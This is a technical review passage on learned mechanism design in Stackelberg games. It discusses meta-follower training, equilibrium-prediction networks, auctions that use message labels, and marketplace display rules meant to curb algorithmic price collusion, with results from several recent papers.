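| | Mean price | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
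|---|---|---|---|
| **Seller leads** | 0.656 | 3.281 | 1.019 |
| **Buyer leads** | 0.235 | 1.173 | 2.425 |

Leaders in both roles started with a price of 0.5 for every trade, and most of the price change came in the first fifth of training. The mean prices were the same in another 100 episodes per policy.

Each player clearly does better by leading, but the price alone doesn't explain the difference in payoffs. When the lead passes from seller to buyer, the seller loses about 2.1 and the buyer gains only 1.4. The payments cancel out, so the remaining 0.7 must come from the shooting. The same pretrained meta-buyer shoots in every run when the seller leads, while 25 separately trained buyers shoot when the buyer leads, and they hit fewer aliens.

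### How good the responses were

Before training the leaders, Gerstgrasser and colleagues checked that the meta-followers reacted in the right direction. The meta-buyer bought and fired all five bullets at prices up to 0.5, fewer as the price rose further, and none at a price of 1. The meta-seller kept its bullets when the buyer's threshold was 0 or 0.1. It sold all five at thresholds of 0.2 and above, and charged more when the buyer would pay more.

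They did not verify that these were best responses, and their figures show that the meta-seller's was not. At the start of the buyer-led runs, every threshold was 0.5 and the meta-seller had this information, so it could have charged 0.5 for every bullet it sold. It charged 0.426 on average. It probably learned to leave a margin because its prices vary randomly during training and a price just above the threshold loses the sale.

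The leading buyers did not quite reach their optimum either. The meta-seller had sold all five bullets for less than 0.2 each when every threshold was 0.2, but these buyers still paid 0.235 after training. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that leading moves the price in the leader's favour, but weaker evidence of what the equilibrium price is.

In early runs with the general-purpose network, the meta-seller's prices did not reliably vary with the buyer's thresholds. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the pricing part with a custom component that feeds the threshold for the current trade directly into the price. The fix was sensible, but it weakens the case that the method will work on a new problem without similar adjustments. The researchers also trained only one set of meta-followers and used it in all the leader runs, so the variation between runs does not measure how much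 the results would change with different meta-followers.

The method's biggest limitation for policy design is that it so far handles only one follower. When there are several, each one's best response depends on the others as well as on the leader. Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave open what the context should then contain and how to train the followers together.

A large population of similar followers may be easier to handle. In *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation*, Corecco, Thoma and colleagues (2025) replace *N* interchangeable followers with an infinite population. They prove that, if the game is sufficiently smooth, the approximation error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*N*. The problem stays the same size however many followers there are, but the program must still iterate towards an equilibrium for each new set of rules.

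### Predicting equilibria and tracking followers

Two recent methods offer other ways to avoid recomputing the response from scratch. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) trains a neural network in advance to predict the equilibrium of any game up to a certain size, then freezes it. Another network proposes rules, such as payments to workers, that define a game, and the frozen network predicts how people will play it. The program then differentiates through that prediction to calculate how a small change in the rules would affect the designer's result.

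This approach covers interaction among the followers, which the meta-follower method does not, but it requires stronger assumptions. The followers must act once and simultaneously, and they must play the particular equilibrium that the network predicts. Their payoffs must also change smoothly with the rules. Thoma and colleagues use correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by ignoring it. They also use coarse correlated equilibria, in which players must decide whether to obey before they see the recommendation. A game can have many equilibria of either kind, so the network predicts the most random one. Thoma and colleagues tolerate gains of up to 0.01 from deviating so that the predicted equilibrium changes smoothly with the payoffs.

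They also measured how well their designs performed when an exact solver replaced the network's prediction. In one task, an employer pays two workers according to the outcome, without seeing what either did, and the gain is the increase in the employer's payoff. In the other, taxes encourage two players to spread their jobs across machines, and the gain is the reduction in the time the busiest machine needs.

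| Task | Equilibrium | Gain with predicted equilibrium | Gain with exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Correlated | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Contracts | Coarse correlated | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Scheduling | Correlated | 0.339 | 0.096 |
| Scheduling | Coarse correlated | 0.211 | 0.050 |

In the worst of these cases, four-fifths of the predicted gain disappeared. Thoma and colleagues suspect that the network proposing the rules had learned to exploit errors in the network predicting the equilibrium. They suggest continuing to train the predictor on the games that the proposing network generates. A leader trained against a frozen meta-follower could exploit its mistakes in the same way, and the same remedy might help. Retraining the follower against the finished leader, as in the matrix games, takes little compute and can detect the problem.

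Frankel, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Time Convergence Rates in Stochastic Stackelberg Games with Smooth Algorithmic Agents*, return to followers that keep learning while the leader changes its decisions. Each change moves the equilibrium the followers are approaching, and their learning is noisy, so the leader has to limit how far it moves the equilibrium if they are to keep up. Frankel and colleagues design algorithms that do this and prove how quickly they track the equilibrium.

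The proofs require conditions that rule out the trap in the Battle of the Sexes. According to Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the followers' game must be smooth and strongly monotone, which ensures a single equilibrium, and each round of learning must tend to bring the followers closer to that equilibrium. To guarantee that the leader approaches the best commitment overall, its loss, accounting for the followers' response, must also be strongly convex, meaning shaped like a bowl with one lowest point.

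The restaurant game does not have this shape. Suppose the leader goes to A with probability *p*. The follower prefers B until *p* passes 2/3, and until then the leader earns 1 − *p*. Increasing *p* slightly from 0 therefore makes the leader worse off, although it would earn 2 at *p* = 1. Rules that hide a seller whose price is too high create similar jumps, because the seller's sales drop to zero at once. A platform that uses such rules cannot rely on these guarantees, and may have to let its sellers relearn for every rule it tries.

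## Learned rules for auctions and online marketplaces

In two of their 2026 experiments, Gerstgrasser and colleagues let the followers relearn for every rule. In one, a designer sells an item to two buyers. In the other, a marketplace decides which of two sellers its customers see. A single meta-follower could not replace the followers because they affect one another, but both problems are small enough for the followers to relearn repeatedly.

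### Selling one item to two buyers

The first experiment starts from the sequential price mechanisms of the group's 2021 work, in which each buyer gets a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Buyers gain nothing by holding out, so they accept any price below what the item is worth to them. The designer wants to maximise welfare, which here means the item's value to whoever gets it. Payments don't count towards welfare because they only transfer money.

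Suppose Buyer 1 values the item at 0.2 with probability 0.8 and at 1 otherwise, while Buyer 2 values it at 0 or 0.4 with equal probability. A designer who could see the values would always pick the buyer with the higher one, for an expected welfare of

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.2) = 0.440.$$

A designer who knows only the probabilities does best by offering the item to Buyer 2 at 0.2 and, if Buyer 2 refuses, giving it to Buyer 1 for free. Buyer 2 accepts half the time, which yields welfare of 0.4. Otherwise Buyer 1 gets the item, which yields 0.36 on average, so expected welfare is 0.38. All of the lost welfare comes from the one case in ten where Buyer 2 takes an item that Buyer 1 values at 1. Offering the item to Buyer 1 first at a high price would avoid this loss, but the item would go unsold whenever both buyers had low values, and expected welfare would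 fall to 0.36.

Now let each buyer send one of two labels, "low" or "high", before the offers start. The best mechanism uses the labels like this:

| Buyer 1's label | Buyer 2's label | First offer |
|---|---|---|
| Either | Low | Buyer 1, at price 0 |
| Low | High | Buyer 2, at price 0.2 |
| High | High | Buyer 1, at price 0.4 |

After one buyer refuses, the other can have the item for free. If both buyers are honest, the item always goes to the buyer who values it most, and welfare reaches 0.440.

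Neither buyer gains by lying, either. When Buyer 1 values the item at 1, saying "high" earns 0.8 on average and saying "low" earns 0.5. When the value is 0.2, Buyer 1 earns 0.1 with either label. Buyer 2 earns 0.16 by honestly saying "high" and nothing by saying "low". The price of 0.4 is essential because a low-value Buyer 1 would also say "high" if that won the item for free.

The learning program cannot assume that buyers are honest, since most mechanisms it tries reward some kind of lie. So during the response phase, the buyers learn how to use the labels through an algorithm called multiplicative weights. For each value a buyer might have, the algorithm keeps a probability for each label, and these probabilities start out equal. At each update, it draws a value for each buyer and calculates what each label would earn against the other buyer's current probabilities. It multiplies each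 label's probability by 1.1 raised to the power of that payoff, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If Buyer 1 values the item at 1 and Buyer 2 is honest, the odds that Buyer 1 says "high" grow by about 2.9% per update on average. After 100 such updates, Buyer 1 says "high" about 95% of the time.

The updates stop once no buyer, whatever their value, could gain more than 0.05 on average by switching to one fixed label. The buyers' behaviour is then an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, in a version that allows for private values. The 0.05 tolerance is fairly loose compared with the 0.16 that Buyer 2 earns by saying "high" in the example, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues say the buyers often met stricter conditions.

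They trained 25 leaders on the example and 25 on each of four harder problems. In the harder problems, both buyers draw from three to six equally spaced values between 0 and 1 but still have only two labels. The welfare with messages is the average across the runs' best checkpoints, while the last column describes the runs' final policies.

| Values per buyer | Full efficiency | Best without messages | Learned, with messages | Final policies fully efficient |
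|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4400 | 0.3800 | 0.4400 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.7222 | 0.6667 | 0.7222 | 96% |
| 4 | 0.7083 | 0.6667 | 0.7058 | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7000 | 0.6500 | 0.6896 | 0% |
| 6 | 0.6944 | 0.6500 | 0.6838 | 0% |

At its best checkpoint, every run beat the best possible mechanism without messages, a strong baseline because Gerstgrasser and colleagues calculated it exactly. Even with six values, messages recovered about three-quarters of the welfare that this mechanism loses. With five values, a fifth of the runs reached full efficiency and then lost it, so unstable training is at least part of the problem. With six, no run reached full efficiency, possibly because two labels are not enough.

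A standard second-price auction would also be fully efficient in these problems, because it gives buyers a reason to state their exact values. The experiment is more interesting as a test of how much a designer can achieve when each buyer sends only one word.

### Hiding overpriced sellers

The marketplace experiment is about algorithmic collusion. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simulated sellers using Q-learning to set prices can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without being programmed to collude. Antitrust law probably doesn't cover this, because the sellers never make an agreement. A platform might still prevent it through its "buy box", the part of the page that determines which sellers customers see.

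Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, trained a platform to do this. Two sellers with a cost of 1 repeatedly choose among five prices from 0.95 to 2.1. Customers see only the sellers whose price is at or below a threshold, which can depend on the prices both have just posted. The platform's reward is consumer surplus, the expected benefit to customers after they have paid:

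$$U = 0.25 \, \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j \text{ displayed}} e^{(2-p_j)/0.25}\Big)$$

*U* rises when prices fall or when customers are shown more sellers. At a price of 1.55, for example, *U* is 0.643 with two sellers displayed and 0.488 with one, so hiding a seller hurts customers unless it lowers prices.

In ten runs, the learned rules brought surplus close to its maximum of about 0.94, with both sellers on display and charging the lowest price above cost. They did much better than two rules that Justin Johnson and colleagues designed by hand. Both of those rules always show a single seller, chosen by current prices in one rule and by current and past prices in the other. When the platform learned alongside the sellers and collected reward at every step, it did not beat the better of the hand-designed rules.

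However, the comparison was uneven. Brero and colleagues scored the hand-designed rules after the sellers had finished learning, but they stopped the sellers facing the learned rules after 50,000 steps, when those sellers were still choosing prices at random about 60% of the time. They switched this randomness off for scoring. The results therefore don't show whether the sellers would have colluded if they had kept learning.

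The abstract describes the learned rules as robust to "different behavior models" and to unfamiliar costs. The different behavior came from Q-learning sellers that restarted exploration at random times instead of at the start of each episode. Training also worked when the platform could not see the sellers' internal estimates, and whether products were more or less similar to each other.

Brero and colleagues trained the platform with sellers whose cost was 1, then tested it with costs of 1.38 and 1.67. Rules with ordinary training could perform badly, because a threshold just above the old cost hides every seller once costs rise. Rules that responded to posted prices performed much better at the new costs if 40% of reward-phase prices were random during training. A constant threshold gave zero surplus at these costs even with this training.

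### Sellers with hidden costs

Gerstgrasser and colleagues added uncertainty about costs to the problem. Both sellers now have a cost of either 1.0 or 1.5, with equal probability. The sellers know the cost, but the platform sees only their prices. There are 15 possible prices from 1.0 to 2.1, and for each pair of prices the display rule shows both sellers, the cheaper one or neither, except that a seller charging 1.0 always appears. For each response, the sellers keep learning until neither seller's preferred price has changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds.

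Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared 25 learned rules with two simpler designs. The first is a fixed cap that hides any seller charging more than 1.55, which was the best of the 15 possible caps. The second, the "clipped-minimum" rule, shows both sellers when neither charges more than 1.31. Otherwise it shows only the cheaper one, or both if they tie, and it never shows a seller charging more than 1.55. The researchers chose this rule's two limits by testing all 120 combinations.

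| Display rule | Surplus at cost 1.0 | Surplus at cost 1.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Clipped minimum | 0.828 | 0.643 | 0.736 |
| Learned, mean of 25 runs | 0.805 | 0.590 | 0.697 |
| Learned, median | 0.843 | 0.643 | 0.743 |
| Best of 10,000 random rules | 0.514 | 0.413 | 0.464 |

The 8.4% gain reported in the paper's abstract compares the learned rules' mean score with the fixed cap's. The learned rules' mean is 5% lower than the clipped-minimum rule's score, a statistically significant difference. Five of the 25 runs scored between 0.538 and 0.579, well below the fixed cap, and the other 20 all scored above it.

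Instead of using an average learned rule, a platform could train several, test them in the simulator and keep the best. The best learned rules scored 0.755, about 2.6% more than the clipped minimum. But to get this small improvement, each training run tried 10,000 rules, compared with 120 for the clipped minimum. The poor result for random search shows that the learning program was doing something useful with those trials.

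The best learned rules work much like the clipped minimum. When the cost is 1.0, both sellers settle at 1.31. A seller who raises its price is no longer shown to buyers and earns nothing, while one who cuts it to 1.24 sells more but earns less on each sale, so its profit falls from 0.152 to 0.133. When the cost is 1.5, both settle at 1.55, the lowest available price above cost. The sellers' behaviour therefore adjusts the price to the cost without the platform needing to know the cost.

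Sellers could profitably charge 1.08, but that price would not last when they are allowed to charge as much as 1.31. If both charged 1.08, either could raise its price to 1.31, stay on display and more than double its profit.

The learned rule that Gerstgrasser and colleagues examined most closely does better because of how sellers reach these prices. At the low cost, all 25 test pairs of sellers reached 1.31 under this rule, but only 20 did under the clipped minimum. The other five got stuck at 1.47 or 1.55. The two rules treat equal prices identically but differ at 70 of the 210 combinations of unequal prices. Sellers try those combinations while experimenting, and what they earn from them affects the prices they settle on.

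### Other sellers and other simulators

This advantage may not transfer to other learning algorithms. The incentives at 1.31 and 1.55 follow from single-round profits, so they would matter to any seller that cares about profit. The extra reliability, however, comes from the path one algorithm takes, with one learning rate and one exploration schedule. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that whether it holds with other algorithms "remains a question for future work". The robustness results from 2022 do not settle this, because every seller was still a Q-learner.

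Algorithms other than Q-learning behave differently. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), sellers that used deep reinforcement learning started raising prices as soon as they could, unlike Q-learners, and in some runs reached collusive prices sooner. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that two sellers run by language models settled into collusion after about 195 rounds on average. When a language-model seller faced a Q-learner instead, it tried to establish high prices, but the Q-learner did not respond and lasting collusion never emerged.

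Even among Q-learners, collusion seems to depend on whether the sellers learned together. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) froze trained sellers and paired them with partners from other runs, and coordination fell by 80%. A display rule tuned to pairs that learn together from scratch may therefore work differently on sellers that arrive already trained.

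*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) points out that Q-learning is too slow to be practical for learning in a live market, so real sellers would probably arrive with their algorithms already trained. If sellers changed their prices once an hour, the 100,000 stable rounds at the end of each simulated response would take more than 11 years.

A simulator can also be misleading if it omits part of the market. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) studies Q-learning sellers that choose both prices and advertising bids. When enough customers have high search costs, the sellers learn to collude on lower bids. This reduces their costs enough that prices fall below the competitive level. A platform that designed its display rule in a simulator without advertising might try to break up collusion that was helping its customers.

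Optimisation makes such errors more dangerous because a learning program can find and exploit them. Thoma and colleagues suspected that this happened in their contract and scheduling tasks. Gerstgrasser and colleagues acknowledge the risk and recommend robustness tests, monitoring after deployment and retraining.

Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, make a broader case against trusting simulated societies in which language models play people, such as the workers in *LLM Economist*. A model can sound like a taxpayer without deciding as a taxpayer would, and small changes in the wording of a persona can alter the results. They also argue that institutions, incentives and the information people see often affect collective outcomes more than conversations among agents do, so a simulation's results hold only under its assumptions.

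Li and Tao ask researchers to specify the environment, to check that conclusions survive changes that shouldn't matter, and to report how results vary with the assumptions. The marketplace experiment is well specified, since its rules, payoffs and learning algorithm are all explicit and the code is public. It shows less about how the results vary with the assumptions, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues varied the sellers' random seeds and costs but not how the sellers learn.

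### Learning from real followers

A designer could avoid some of these errors by learning from real followers instead. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies a leader who plays the same game for *T* rounds. In every round, each of *n* followers has one of *K* private types, such as a high or low cost, and the leader does not know how likely the types are. Regret is the total amount the leader loses by not playing the best strategy from the start. If regret grows in proportion to √*T*, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, although halving it takes four times as many rounds.

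With *L* actions for the leader and *A* for each follower, the bounds are as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| What the leader sees after each round | Bound on regret |
|---|---|
| Types, which are independent | √(min{*L*, *nK*} · *T*) |
| Types, which may be correlated | √(min{*L*, *Kⁿ*} · *T*) |
| Only the followers' actions | min{√(*nᴸKᴸA²ᴸL*), *Kⁿ*} · √*T* |

When the leader sees the followers' types, the number of followers matters surprisingly little. Twenty followers with three possible types each can form about 3.5 billion combinations, too many for any leader to learn how likely each one is, but the leader only needs to know what its own strategies would earn. Personnat and colleagues divide those strategies into regions within which every type of follower keeps the same best response. Inside a region, payoff is a linear function that the leader can estimate from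 a modest number of rounds, and there are far fewer regions than combinations of types.

Seeing only actions is more realistic but much harder. If the leader and each of those 20 followers have two actions, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss until about round 115,000. Such a guarantee is useless to a tax authority that changes its rates once a year, though a platform that can run many short trials might get some use from it.

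The assumptions are also stronger than those behind the simulated experiments. The leader must know exactly what each type of follower wants. Followers must respond perfectly to the current strategy without thinking about future rounds, and one follower's payoff cannot depend on what the others do. Competing sellers violate the last condition. Some of the bounds still hold without it if the leader sees the followers' types, but the bounds for a leader who sees only actions do not. This work therefore gives no guarantee for a marketplace that sees competing sellers' prices but not their costs.

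### Choosing the objective

Even with a perfect model of the followers, a designer would still have to choose what the rules should achieve. The rules in the marketplace experiment are trained to maximise consumer surplus, part of which comes out of sellers' profits. At the high cost, each seller makes a profit of about 0.02 per round under the best learned rules, compared with 0.15 at the low cost. Real sellers, unlike the simulated ones, might leave, and customers would then lose the variety that the rules were supposed to protect. A commercial platform may also care more about its own fees than about either group.

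In *Position*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) propose Social Environment Design, a framework in which participants vote on the objective at the start of each round. A designer then acts as a Stackelberg leader and sets rules to pursue that objective. The participants live under those rules for a while, and the next vote starts from the resulting state of the economy. The framework can also limit how much the designer may change the rules.

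The choice of objective can change which rules are best. Suppose one set of rules gives two people payoffs of 10 and 2, and another gives them 5 each. The first set has the higher total, 12 to 10. The second is better for the worse-off person, 5 to 2, and has the higher product, 25 to 20. Zhang and colleagues include all three objectives among their examples.

Zhang and colleagues' worked example is a game in which players pick apples that never grow back once an area is bare. The designer taxes the harvest in three brackets and shares the revenue equally. Its objective is a weighted mix of the total harvest and the harvest of the player with the fewest apples. The "vote" sets the weight on the total equal to the players' average selfishness, which the program already has, so players don't cast ballots and can't lie about their preferences. Zhang and colleagues released the code without experimental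 results.

They leave open how to stop people from misreporting their preferences, how to protect minorities and how to model voters who don't behave like optimisers. Voting on the objective also requires someone to decide first which objectives appear on the ballot, who may vote and how to count the votes.
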